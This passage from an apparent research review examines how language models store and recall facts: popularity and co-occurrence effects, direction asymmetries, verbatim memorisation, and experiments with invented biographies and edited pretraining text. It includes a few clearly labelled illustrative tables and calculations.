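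*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) uses monthly views of an item's Wikipedia page to estimate how much people discuss it on the web. Counting mentions in training text instead takes enormous computation, and outsiders can't do it for models such as GPT-3, whose training text is private. But page views show what people read when the researcher checks, so an actor who became famous last month may have a million views and barely appear in the text that a two-year-old model learned from.

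Researchers can count names in a model's training text when that text is public. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't*, He, He and colleagues (2025; not the group that tested LLaDA) did so for Dolma, the 11-terabyte text collection used to train the OLMo models. For each item, they searched for every listed name and added up the matches.

But names are ambiguous. "Buffalo" can mean a city in New York, its football team or an animal, so a plain text search for the city also counts mentions of the other two. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by working out which Wikidata item each mention in English Wikipedia refers to. It combines the links that Wikipedia's editors add, software that matches names to Wikidata items, and software that traces phrases such as "the team" back to a name. A language model checked the passages found this way for 1,000 items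 and judged that more than 97% really mentioned the item. The figure was 84% when passages were found by searching for each item's main name with exact capitals, and 27% when they were found by searching for all its names and ignoring capitals. He and colleagues also searched for all names, so their counts probably include many false matches.

Other researchers count how often the subject and object appear together. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) count documents that mention both. Christoph and colleagues count sentences, and Gottesman and colleagues count the passages they split the text into for training. Two famous names, such as Elvis Presley and Valletta, can still have a low joint count.

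These measures can rank the same items very differently. He and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between the logarithms of their Dolma counts and of the number of Wikidata triples for each item, so one measure accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. False matches probably explain some of the disagreement, but a researcher who switched measures would still be testing many different "rare" items.

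### How accuracy rises with popularity

Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 Wikidata relations. Each question comes from a template with the subject filled in, so PopQA is an SV? test in question form. Any object that Wikidata lists counts as correct. GPT-3 got 35% right and GPT-Neo 20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, got 25%. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, the two models got 19% and 16%. This implies scores of about 41% and 29% on the other questions, so GPT-3's lead was about 13 points on those and only three on the least popular. The team concluded that making models larger mostly helps them learn popular facts.

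Some of the correct answers about obscure subjects were probably guesses. For relations with few possible answers, such as country and sport, the models scored well even when the subject was obscure. The team suggests the models used clues in the names or gave the most common answer. For relations that are harder to guess, such as a film's director, scores were lower and rose more clearly with the subject's popularity.

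Other early studies found the same overall pattern. Kandpal and colleagues reported that models answered more questions correctly when the subject and the answer appeared together in more training documents. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reported lower accuracy on less popular items.

Christoph and colleagues could measure the effect more directly because they trained the models themselves. They trained eight models, with between 172 million and 432 million parameters, on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact in BEAR, they counted the sentences that mention both the subject and the object. The models got 26% to 33% of the facts right when there were fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79% to 89% when there were more. The team summarised the results with a curve, in which x is the number of sentences:

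F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The exponent α is larger for models that learn more from each sentence, and it ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. For the best model (α = 0.120), the curve gives 19% after one sentence, 34% after ten, 49% after 100 and 62% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase adds about 12 to 15 percentage points.

The curve starts at 12% for facts with no matching sentences, well above BEAR's chance level of 4.7%. The team suggests that the models make educated guesses or that the count misses some statements of the fact. The sentence "She was born there" in a biography, for example, contains neither name. The curve is too low for common facts. It reaches 85% only at about three million matching sentences, but the best model scored 85% on facts with at least 1,024.

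Studies disagree about whether larger models improve more on rare or common facts. In Christoph and colleagues' experiment, the larger model of each design did better on rare facts, while size made no consistent difference on common ones. Gottesman and colleagues tested models with 170 million to one billion parameters, and the larger ones gained on pairs that appear together in at least 100 passages but hardly at all on rarer pairs. The difference may come from the tests, since BEAR lets a model choose from a list, while Gottesman and colleagues' models had to produce the answer. A larger model may have learned a rare fact well enough to pick it from a list but not to produce it.

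Gottesman and colleagues compared five predictors of the same models' accuracy on PopQA: page views for the subject, page views for the answer, the number of passages that mention the subject, the number that mention the answer, and the number that mention both. The number that mention both predicted accuracy best, including for three models from other developers that had trained on more than Wikipedia. The LMEnt-trained models answered about 66% of questions correctly when the subject and answer shared many passages, but only 7.4% overall.

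Repetition doesn't guarantee that a model keeps a fact. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps and checked which facts had appeared since the last test. It learned 8% of the facts that had appeared between one and ten times, and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. One reason may be how the facts were mentioned. Among pairs of items that appeared together more than 1,000 times, the model did better when more of the passages named both explicitly instead of using phrases such as "he" or "the 47th president".

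### Rare items and the models of 2026

The finding that larger models don't learn rare facts comes from tests of models released by 2022. Calderon and colleagues found that the best recent models have stored most rare facts. Their test gives the model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the answer. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and nearly as large a share of the rare ones. Without reasoning, however, it was much worse at recalling the rare facts it had stored than the popular ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had a large gap between popular and rare facts in storage as well as in recall.

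If rare facts are easier to infer from their passages than popular ones, the test would understate the gap in storage. Still, given this result, a small model that fails on a rare triple most likely never learned the fact. If Gemini 3 Pro fails, it is at least as plausible that it had learned the fact but failed to recall it.

Giordano and Razniewski also tested the effect in June 2026, by asking models to list everything they knew about 600 subjects. They sorted the subjects into three groups by the number of statements on their Wikidata pages. The table gives recall against the reference texts, in per cent:

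| Wikidata statements | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 24.2 | 26.4 | 7.5 |
| 20 to 49 | 28.5 | 27.7 | 5.9 |
| 50 or more | 38.7 | 36.2 | 8.1 |

GPT-5.4 covered fewer facts about obscure subjects, but its triples were nearly as accurate, with 76% precision for the least popular group and 79% for the most popular. The difference in recall may come partly from the prompt, which told models that a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and a less popular one perhaps five or ten. A model that followed this advice would list fewer facts about obscure subjects even if it knew as many. Even the least popular subjects were fairly well documented, because each had to have at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

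Researchers who want harder questions now look outside Wikipedia. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) introduces 1,094 questions drawn from web text with little exposure, on the grounds that leading models increasingly give the same standard answers to common questions. Sources may give different accounts of these rare facts, and the test measures how many of the verified accounts a model can recall. A model that has learned only one account could still do badly, so this test is stricter than completing a single triple.

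### Whether models know whole neighbourhoods of a graph

An item's popularity may matter less than the company it keeps. Sahu and colleagues turned the triples of five knowledge graphs into sentences and asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, whether each was true. An item's score K is the share of its triples that the model accepted. For an item v, they then measured how similar its score was to those of the items linked to it:

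H(v) = 1 − average of |K(v) − K(u)| over all neighbours u

If the model accepts 80% of Malta's triples, and 70% and 50% of those for its two neighbours, the differences are 0.1 and 0.3, which gives an H of 0.8. The average H was above 0.5 for every model and graph, and the team concluded that models know neighbouring items to similar degrees. Items with more links also had higher scores, though only slightly higher on T-REx, whose items all come from Wikipedia.

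An average above 0.5 is weak evidence, because unrelated scores can produce it. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and neighbours' scores were unrelated, they would differ by a third on average and H would be 0.67. Neighbours also share at least one triple, which counts towards both scores. The test contained no false sentences, so a model that accepted every sentence would score 1 on every item and H would be 1.

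The team's attempts to predict an item's score provide better evidence. On T-REx, a network that used only the item was off by 19 points on average, and one that also used the item's neighbours was off by 16. Neighbours therefore provide a little information about what a model will accept. The improvement could reflect a stored network of facts, or the tendency of famous items to link to other famous items.

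### Popularity and direction together

He et al. tested whether popularity also makes a model treat the two directions of a fact differently. They used four symmetric relations ("sibling", "spouse", "twinned town" and "borders with"), which avoids comparing different wordings such as "employs" and "employed by".

They sorted the pairs by how often each name appeared in Dolma. Frequent names had at least 100,000 matches, and names in the rarest group had at most 1,000. They asked OLMo 2 32B, a model trained on this text, questions such as "Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named Raul Maradona?" and repeated each question with the names swapped. The model could only answer "Yes" or "No". The table gives the percentage of pairs for which it answered "Yes". "Forwards" means that Wikidata's subject comes first in the question.

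| Relation | Frequent subject, rare object: forwards | Backwards | Rare subject, frequent object: forwards | Backwards | Both frequent: forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 70.9 | 45.0 | 42.1 | 66.4 | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| Sibling | 78.6 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| Twinned town | 17.6 | 11.0 | 9.5 | 17.1 | 23.1 | 23.2 |
| Borders with | 14.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 67.4 | 67.6 |

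For the first three relations, OLMo did better when the frequent name came first, whether that name was Wikidata's subject or its object. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference. The gap for spouses shrank as the rarer name became more common, from 25.9 points in the rarest group to 17.9 and then 9.0.

The same pattern appeared for spouses in three smaller models, OLMo 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but not for borders. With a frequent subject and a rare object, Llama answered "Yes" to 41.2% of the forward questions and 46.0% of the backward ones, the reverse of what the team expected.

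To check that the differences were not due to chance, the team used McNemar's test, which compares two yes-or-no results for the same items. There were 1,005 couples with a frequent subject and a rare object. The percentages imply that OLMo recognised about 713 of them forwards and 452 backwards. The paper doesn't say how many it recognised both ways, so the split in this table is invented to fit the totals:

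| | Recognised backwards | Not recognised backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised forwards | 400 | 313 |
| Not recognised forwards | 52 | 240 |

The test ignores the 640 couples that gave the same result both ways. If direction made no difference, the other 365 should divide about equally between "forwards only" and "backwards only". The statistic measures how far they depart from that:

χ² = (313 − 52)² / (313 + 52) ≈ 187

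A χ² above 10.8 would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The conclusion doesn't depend on the invented split, because the difference in the numerator is always 713 − 452 = 261 and the denominator, the number of couples with different results in the two directions, must be between 261 and 845. χ² must therefore be between about 81 and 261. For the 700 couples in which both names were frequent, the totals were about 466 and 471. If 45 of those couples gave different results in the two directions, χ² would be 5² / 45 ≈ 0.56, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

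A small p-value shows that OLMo's answers depend on the order of the names. It is less clear that its knowledge does, partly because of how the team counted successes. They used up to six names for each item, so a question could have up to 36 versions, and OLMo passed if it answered "Yes" to any of them. If each of 36 versions had an independent 2% chance of producing a mistaken "Yes", a model that knew nothing would pass 1 − 0.98³⁶ ≈ 52% of the time. Real answers to such similar questions are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still inflate the scores. It can't alone create a gap between the directions, because both get the same number of chances. The versions also differ only in the names, so they don't test whether OLMo recognises the fact in other wordings.

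A more serious problem is that He and colleagues report no test with false statements, using pairs who are not married or not siblings. A model that tends to answer "Yes" when a question opens with a famous name would produce their results without any information about the couples. Suppose OLMo also answered "Yes" for 60% of false couples with the famous name first and 34% with the obscure name first. The 26-point gap between the directions would then come entirely from this tendency.

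Some of the results suggest that a model's readiness to agree affects its answers. Qwen accepted 44.3% of the twinned-town pairs in which both names were frequent when the team asked a question, but 86.9% when it had to mark a statement "True" or "False". The facts were the same, so most of that difference must come from the form of the prompt. Calderon and colleagues found no gap between the directions in a multiple-choice test, where a habit of saying "Yes" can't help, though their models were mostly newer and larger.

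He and colleagues suspect that the gap, if real, comes from the order in which the names appear in text. Writers tend to make the famous person the subject of a sentence, and subjects usually come first, so next-token training would mostly teach the step from the famous name to the obscure one. This would be an instance of the reversal curse in ordinary pretraining. The team didn't count how often each name came first in Dolma, though their index of the text would be a starting point.

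The design controls for the frequency of each name and the number of times they appear together by asking about the same pair in both directions. An undirected association between the names would not produce a gap between the two directions, and neither would a single stored triple that the model could retrieve equally well from either name.

### What the three views predict

All three views of completion tests can explain why accuracy rises with popularity. If correct completions show reusable knowledge, accuracy rises because the training text states popular facts more often. If they show guessing and word association, it rises because models tend to produce common names and link words that often occur together. If the tests underestimate models' knowledge, it rises because popular facts are easier to recall.

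The views start to make different predictions when a researcher separately varies how often the training text mentions the subject, the object, and the two together. Suppose the text states each of several marriages exactly 20 times, but only some of the people are famous. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the predictions. In each cell, the first number is the percentage correct on the SV? test and the second is the percentage correct on the ?VO test.

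| Subject | Object | Reusable fact | Guessing famous names | Word association | Fact stored but hard to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Frequent | 60 / 60 | 70 / 70 | 30 / 30 | 70 / 70 |
| Frequent | Rare | 60 / 60 | 30 / 70 | 30 / 70 | 70 / 30 |
| Rare | Frequent | 60 / 60 | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 | 30 / 70 |
| Rare | Rare | 60 / 60 | 30 / 30 | 70 / 70 | 30 / 30 |

If the model has learned reusable facts, its accuracy should depend only on how often the training text states the marriage, so all four rows are the same. A model that guesses famous names does well whenever the answer is famous, meaning the object in the SV? test and the subject in the ?VO test. A model that has stored the fact but has trouble recalling it does well whenever the name in the prompt is famous, because a famous name gives it more ways to find the fact.

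The strength of a word association depends on how exclusive it is. If the text mentions an obscure woman 25 times and her husband appears in 20 of them, her name is strongly associated with his. If it mentions a famous woman 100,000 times, 20 mentions of her husband are easily outweighed by her other associations. This matches Elazar and colleagues' finding that BERT was more likely to answer with the object that appeared most often alongside the subject.

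A popularity curve usually compares the top and bottom rows, where guessing famous names and difficulty of recall predict the same scores. Famous pairs also appear together more often in real text, which would raise scores in the top row under the other two explanations as well. Only the middle rows, where only one member of the pair is famous, separate guessing from difficulty of recall.

The results of He and colleagues resemble the last column, because OLMo did better when the question began with the famous name. But the question contained both names, so OLMo had nothing to recall, and a tendency to agree could explain the pattern. GPT-4's difficulty in naming celebrities from their parents also fits the last column, and suggests that GPT-4 doesn't simply guess famous names. This difficulty fits the reversal curse equally well if GPT-4's training text usually mentioned the celebrity first.

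LMEnt found that joint counts predict accuracy best, which is consistent with both reusable facts and word association. Another experiment by Gottesman and colleagues is some evidence against association alone. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked it to complete the same sentence. As expected, it repeated the false answer less often when the subject and the true answer had appeared together many times in training. But it also repeated the false answer less often when the subject had frequently appeared with that answer. If association drove its answers, seeing France and Rome together often should have made it more likely to repeat "Rome". The model may instead have learned how the two are related, which would make it less likely to accept the false claim. However, it had only a billion parameters.

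### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could test these predictions by adding invented couples to a model's pretraining text. For each couple, they would set the number of sentences that mention each person alone and the number that state the marriage. Half of the marriage statements would name the husband first and half the wife, so that word order could not favour either direction. Combining three levels of repetition, such as 2, 20 and 200 statements, with the four combinations of frequent and rare names would give 12 groups. Reliably distinguishing 60% accuracy from 70% takes about 350 couples in each group, or about 4,200 in all.

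To separate learning the fact from word association, the researchers would add pairs of people whose names appear together just as often, but in sentences that don't mention a marriage, such as "Both attended the opera in March". If the model named these people as spouses as often as it did the real couples, it would be relying on association. The researchers would also ask about false couples with the same mix of frequent and rare names, and subtract the rate at which the model accepts them from the rate at which it accepts real ones. They would test the model with multiple-choice questions as well as completions. If a rare name in the prompt lowered completion scores but not multiple-choice scores, the model would be having trouble recalling the fact.

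The result would apply directly only to small models, since few researchers could afford to repeat it at the scale of a commercial one. For larger open models, they could look for real couples whose names appear together equally often in the training text but differ in how often each appears alone. A regression could then estimate the separate effects:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b log(1 + S) + c log(1 + O) + d log(1 + J)

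In this model, p is the chance of a correct completion, S and O are how often the text mentions the subject and the object, and J is how often it states the marriage. The coefficients for S, O and J are b, c and d. In the SV? test, if the language model has learned reusable facts, only d should be clearly above zero. If it guesses famous names, c should be positive. If facts about rarely mentioned subjects are harder to recall, b should be positive, and if the language model relies on word association, b should be negative. In the ?VO test, the predictions for b and c swap. This analysis needs mentions linked to entities, because false matches in string counts would make S and O less accurate and could make J look more important than it is.

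## Whether a correct completion can be told from recited text

Models do best on popular facts, which are also the facts repeated most often in the same words in training text, so a model that completes a sentence correctly may only be reciting it. Asking for the triple itself doesn't avoid the problem, because pretraining text often includes portions of the graphs, and a model that gives a correct DBpedia URI may be reciting a line from a data file.

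The test questions may be in the training text too. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text with chosen passages inserted, including questions and answers from PopQA, Mallen and colleagues' popularity test. Inserting an item once was enough to raise accuracy.

### Verbatim memorisation

Researchers have a standard way to measure recitation of long text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain some k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model outputs exactly s when it is given p and always chooses the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

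In their experiments, s was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words. Other researchers use different lengths. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) gives the model 32 tokens and checks the next 32. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a softer measure, the memorisation score, which is the share of the n tokens in the continuation that match the original:

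score = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[xᵢ = yᵢ]

Here xᵢ is the model's token at position i and yᵢ is the original one.

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether a model could produce the right continuation without being trained on the text. On a sample weighted towards repeated passages, GPT-Neo 1.3B, which was trained on the text, completed 40% exactly. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on a different collection, completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. So most of GPT-Neo's exact continuations were memorised.

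An exact match with the training text can show that a model has memorised a long passage, but not a one-word answer. Suppose a model that has never read a passage would still predict each of its tokens correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption. Its chance of reproducing 50 tokens in a row would be 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, so an exact match is overwhelming evidence of memorisation. But when the question is Malta's capital, a model that has memorised one sentence is about as likely to answer "Valletta" as one that knows the fact. A comparison model wouldn't help, because its training text would also state Malta's capital. Every correct completion of the sentence would count as extractable under the formal definition, since the sentence is almost certainly in the training data.

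*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, which means reproducing the training text exactly, from factual memorisation, which means giving its content in different words, for example by answering a question about a document. The one-word completion "Valletta" fits both definitions.

Carlini and colleagues found that a six-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of their sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. A completion prompt has perhaps six tokens, so it is unlikely to make a model recite a long article. A recited completion is more likely to come from a short sentence that many pages repeat.

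### Codes that a model cannot work out

Arbitrary identifiers are the clearest case of memorisation, because nothing about a concept reveals its code. Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, gave four models the names of concepts and asked for the codes. In the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, "kidney development" is GO:0001822 and "kidney morphogenesis" is GO:0060993. They also used Uberon, a catalogue of anatomy, the World Health Organization's disease classification ICD-10, and a sample of Wikidata. These are the shares of codes that each model got exactly right, in per cent:

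| Source | Concepts | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| Uberon | 15,543 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| ICD-10 | 11,494 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 24.9 | 37.5 |
| Wikidata | 30,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

All four models date from 2024 or earlier. A model that guessed at random among the valid Gene Ontology codes would get about one right on average in the whole catalogue. GPT-4 got about 5,400 right, so it must have memorised them. Correct ICD-10 codes are weaker evidence of memorisation, because the codes have some structure that a model can use to narrow down the answer. For example, codes for respiratory diseases start with J.

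To see why models knew some codes and not others, the team searched Google for pages containing both a concept's name and its code. They sorted the concepts into 50 bands by number of results and compared each band's average accuracy with its frequency. The rank correlation was between 0.85 and 0.99 for the Gene Ontology, depending on the model, and between 0.69 and 0.93 for ICD-10. In some of the most frequent bands, GPT-4 got every Gene Ontology code right.

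The team infers that the models learned the codes mostly from papers and web pages that mention them rather than from the ontologies themselves. The ontology's file lists each concept once, so a model that had learned the codes from that file alone should be about equally accurate on rare and common ones. Pythia's score of zero on Uberon also fits this explanation, because 15,494 of the 15,543 codes never appear in PubMed, a database of medical papers that was part of Pythia's training text.

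The inference is reasonable but has gaps. Averaging over bands makes a correlation look stronger than it would be for single codes. The search results may also include copies of the ontology, which would make direct and indirect exposure hard to separate. A model might learn a code weakly from the file and more strongly from later mentions, so the correlation doesn't show that the file contributed nothing.

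A model that completes (Q233, P36, ___) with Q23800 must have memorised Valletta's code, but it may not have memorised the triple, because it could have learned from ordinary prose that Valletta is the capital of Malta.

### Changing the wording

The cheapest way to look for recited text is to ask the same question in other words, since a memorised sentence should help less when the prompt no longer matches it. Bombieri and colleagues measured how stable a model's answers were when they changed the prompt. If M prompts produce U different answers, the stability is

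1 − (U − 1) / (M − 1)

If prompts in five languages produce three different answers, the stability score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Across the 50 frequency bands of the Gene Ontology, GPT-3.5's stability correlated with its accuracy at 0.85 when the prompt language varied and at 0.95 when the randomness of its output varied. Sending the identical prompt ten times with randomness set to zero did not help identify correct answers, because the models repeated wrong answers as consistently as right ones.

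If a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, that is only weak evidence against recitation, because the training text may contain the new wording too. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) illustrates this with Abraham Lincoln's birthplace. Even if a researcher deleted the exact test question from the training data, the data might still contain "Which city did Abraham Lincoln grow up in?", a French version or an ungrammatical one. Rewording is therefore a better test for facts about an obscure village than for the capital of Malta, which appears in training text in many phrasings.

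### Searching the training text

If the developers have published their training text, a researcher can search it for the completed sentence. This is possible for the OLMo models but not for GPT or Gemini models. Pythia's training collection, the Pile, was once public but was no longer available by the time Bombieri and colleagues ran their tests.

Searching the training text rarely shows whether a model recited a correct completion. For a well-known fact, the search will find the sentence, which shows that the model could have recited it but not that it did. For an obscure fact, the search may find nothing because the text states the fact in a way the search misses.

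Gottesman and colleagues offer a way around the first problem. They saved a copy of the model every 1,000 training steps, and their index links each passage to the step at which the model was trained on it. A researcher can therefore test the copies saved just before and just after the model was first trained on a passage about a given pair of items. If the earlier copy already gives the right answer, it can't be reciting any of the indexed passages about that pair, though the answer may be a guess.

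Labelling the training data of larger models would take a lot of computing time. Labelling the 3.6 billion tokens of English Wikipedia took five days on eight high-end GPUs. OLMo 2 was trained on over a thousand times as many tokens (Wikipedia's total is about 0.09% of them), which would take about 15 years to label on the same hardware.

### Facts that exist only in the experiment

Researchers can control the wording completely if they invent the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one sentence each for date of birth, birthplace, university, subject studied, employer and place of work. They trained models from scratch on these biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Any right answer about the second half had to come from the biographies.

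When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models memorised the text almost perfectly. They predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning they answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly, and a much larger model that had read each biography 1,350 times also scored close to zero. The exception was date of birth, at 33%, which always came straight after the name. Varying the text made a large difference:

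| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One text | 9.7 |
| Five texts in different words, same order of sentences | 41 |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70 |
| Five texts in different words and different orders | 96.6 |

Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one fixed text per person, a classifier could identify a person's employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding sentences together, in effect learning that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta. A question that gives only the person's name doesn't include those details.

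In a fixed text, any earlier words can cue the next fact because they never change. When the order varies, only the name reliably comes before every fact, so the model predicts better if it attaches the facts to the name. With five varied biographies, the classifiers could identify all six attributes almost perfectly right after the name.

This result makes a correct completion somewhat better evidence of an internalised triple than it first appears. An SV? prompt usually gives only a name and a relation, so a model that has only memorised a long article should fail unless the object closely follows the name. A correct answer about an obscure person is therefore evidence against recitation of a long passage, though the model could still be reciting a short sentence.

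A fact may still be usable even if the training text states it in only one way. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave some people in the training data varied biographies, the models also became much better at answering questions about people who had only one. Allen-Zhu and Li call the people with varied biographies "celebrities", by analogy with people who are written about widely on the web.

Their models were small and trained only on biographies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found in a similar setting that shuffling the sentences was critical and that some variety in wording was also necessary. Wei and colleagues tested the idea in more realistic conditions. They made up biographies with attributes from YAGO, another knowledge graph, and inserted each one up to 256 times into 100 billion tokens of web text. After training on 16 copies, their eight-billion-parameter model almost always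 supplied the next detail when given the preceding part of a biography, but it did much worse when given only the name. A version trained on paraphrases instead of identical copies did better on the name-only prompts when the number of copies was high.

The form of the text may also affect how well models learn from graph data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent events and describe them both in documents, such as news articles and blog posts, and in structured lists of facts. They then fine-tuned models on one form or the other. The lists improved question answering least, even though the set of lists was smaller and was repeated more often in training. Training on triples may therefore be a poor way to teach a model facts it can use. They warn, though, that some of the gains may come from learning what the invented material is generally like, not the individual facts.

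### Changing the pretraining text

The strongest designs change what a model reads about real facts and compare it with an otherwise similar model. Oji and colleagues started from their English model and continued its training on Persian text. They prepared several versions of that text, each missing different sentences about the subjects of 500 test triples. The table gives accuracy in Persian on their hard multiple-choice questions, where chance is 20%:

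| Persian training text | Correct in Persian (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0 |
| Complete | 46.6 |
| Without 7.8% of the text, chosen at random from sentences that name no test item | 47.2 |
| Without sentences that name both subject and object | 40.0 |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4 |
| With neutral sentences in place of those that name the subject | 28.0 |

Deleting unrelated sentences did no harm, so the losses in the other rows come from the missing information. In the fourth row, the researchers removed every sentence that names both items, and the model still kept 14 of the 20.6 points it had gained from Persian text. Some of the remaining gain may be knowledge carried over from English, but removing all mentions of the subject lowered the score by another 7.6 points. The model had evidently learned from sentences that name only the subject, perhaps because the object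 appeared in a neighbouring sentence. A corpus search for sentences with both names would have missed this source.

The fifth row tests whether knowledge is independent of its wording. A model that has read no Persian sentence about a person can't answer by reciting one. It answered 39.9% of the Persian questions correctly when it knew the English answer and 24.4% when it didn't. If the second figure is its rate of lucky guesses, the share c of facts that carried over satisfies

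0.399 = c + (1 − c) × 0.244, so c ≈ 20.5%

The true share is probably higher, because some of the correct English answers were also lucky guesses. Even so, only a minority of what this small model learned in English seems to have carried over to Persian. The two languages use different scripts, which may make transfer harder than between, say, English and Italian.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, used software to replace the name of each person, place or organisation throughout the pretraining text with a label such as PERSON74, which stayed the same within a document. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 3.9% on LAMA without a supporting passage, compared with 34.7% for a model trained on the unaltered text. When the prompt included a passage with the relevant information, their model scored higher than the ordinary one, by 48.5% to 43.2%,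 so it could still extract information from text.

The effect grew as the team hid more names. Averaged over LAMA and a second set of questions, accuracy without a passage was 34.1% with no names hidden, 20.9% with half, 9.0% with three quarters and 2.9% with all. Hiding the same amount of text at random lowered it only to 28.7%. LAMA scores therefore depend heavily on the names a model reads in pretraining, which an ordinary comparison of models couldn't establish.

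The experiment can't separate knowledge from recitation, because a model needs the names for both. "Malta" and "Valletta" have to be in the text whether the model memorises one sentence or learns the fact in every wording. Hiding names also stops the model from learning which cities or languages are common answers, so the 3.9% doesn't measure guessing either.

Part of the drop also comes from the test itself. The team replaced the names in the questions too, and "PERSON74 was born in ___" doesn't identify anyone. If the model answers with a label for a city not mentioned in the question, the software can't turn it back into a name. Cohen and colleagues list the same 2.9% average for questions with the real names, but their discussion of that test covers only questions with a supporting passage. They also fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training questions, which may have added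 to the ordinary model's 34.7%. The software missed 10% to 13% of names, so the altered text still contained some facts.

An experiment could separate learned facts from recited text by giving two models the same facts the same number of times and varying only the wording, as Wei and colleagues did with their paraphrased biographies.

### Use in another task

Using a fact in a different task, such as writing a SPARQL query, is better evidence than a completion because the training text is less likely to contain the whole answer. For example, a model could be asked which of two countries has the capital that comes first in the alphabet. With 200 countries there are 19,900 possible pairs. A model that relied on memorised answers would need thousands of them, but one that knows the capitals needs only 200 facts and the alphabet. Guessing would get about half of the answers right, but a score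 well above that would be hard to explain by memorised answers.

Changing the task can also expose memorised test items. Wei and colleagues inserted multiple-choice questions from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, into a model's training data, then tested it on the same questions as sentences with a blank. Its accuracy fell as they inserted more copies, so it had memorised the items in a form it couldn't use on a different task.

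A model can still pass with separate pieces of memorised text. A guidebook may contain an itinerary headed "One day in Malta's capital" that doesn't include the sentence a completion test uses, and public collections of example queries may contain the codes for Malta and "capital". Elhelo and colleagues found that models often learn a fact separately for each question format, so this is more than a theoretical worry.

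A model can also recite a fact as a step towards using it. If it reasons before answering, it can write out "The capital of Malta is Valletta" from memory and then work from that sentence. Berglund and colleagues found that models easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so a recited sentence may be enough for a model to answer a reversed question. This makes no difference to someone who only needs the answer, but it matters a great deal for a claim about how a model stores facts, so a researcher should also run the test with reasoning switched off.

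Whether a model can use what it has memorised also depends on when it is trained on questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of adding them afterwards, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one fixed biography. It had never seen questions about those people, so it must have drawn on their biographies. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that two-stage training encourages memorisation, while mixed training teaches knowledge. A model may therefore fail at a new task because it lacked practice, and not only because of how the fact first appeared.

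### What tests of a closed model can establish

A researcher who can't search or change a closed model's training text can still compare two kinds of prompt. The first is the opening of a likely source, such as the first 50 tokens of the Wikipedia article on Malta, which the researcher uses to check whether the model continues word for word. The second asks for the fact in wording that the source doesn't use.

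| | Answers the reworded questions | Fails the reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the source word for word | The model has memorised the passage and can also give the fact in other words | Recitation is the likeliest explanation of a correct completion |
| Does not continue it | The model has probably learned the fact, perhaps from other text | Neither test gives evidence that it has |

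The bottom row is less certain, because the model might have reproduced the passage if given a longer opening, and a commercial model may decline to reproduce text. In the top left cell, the model may be answering reworded questions from the memorised passage or from something else.

If the model has no access to web search, a correct completion shows that the answer came from its parameters rather than a web page it looked up. If the wrong options are plausible or the answer is an arbitrary code, a lucky guess can also be unlikely. But a correct completion can't show how often the model read the fact in training, whether it had already seen a supposedly new wording, or whether it would have answered correctly without one particular source.

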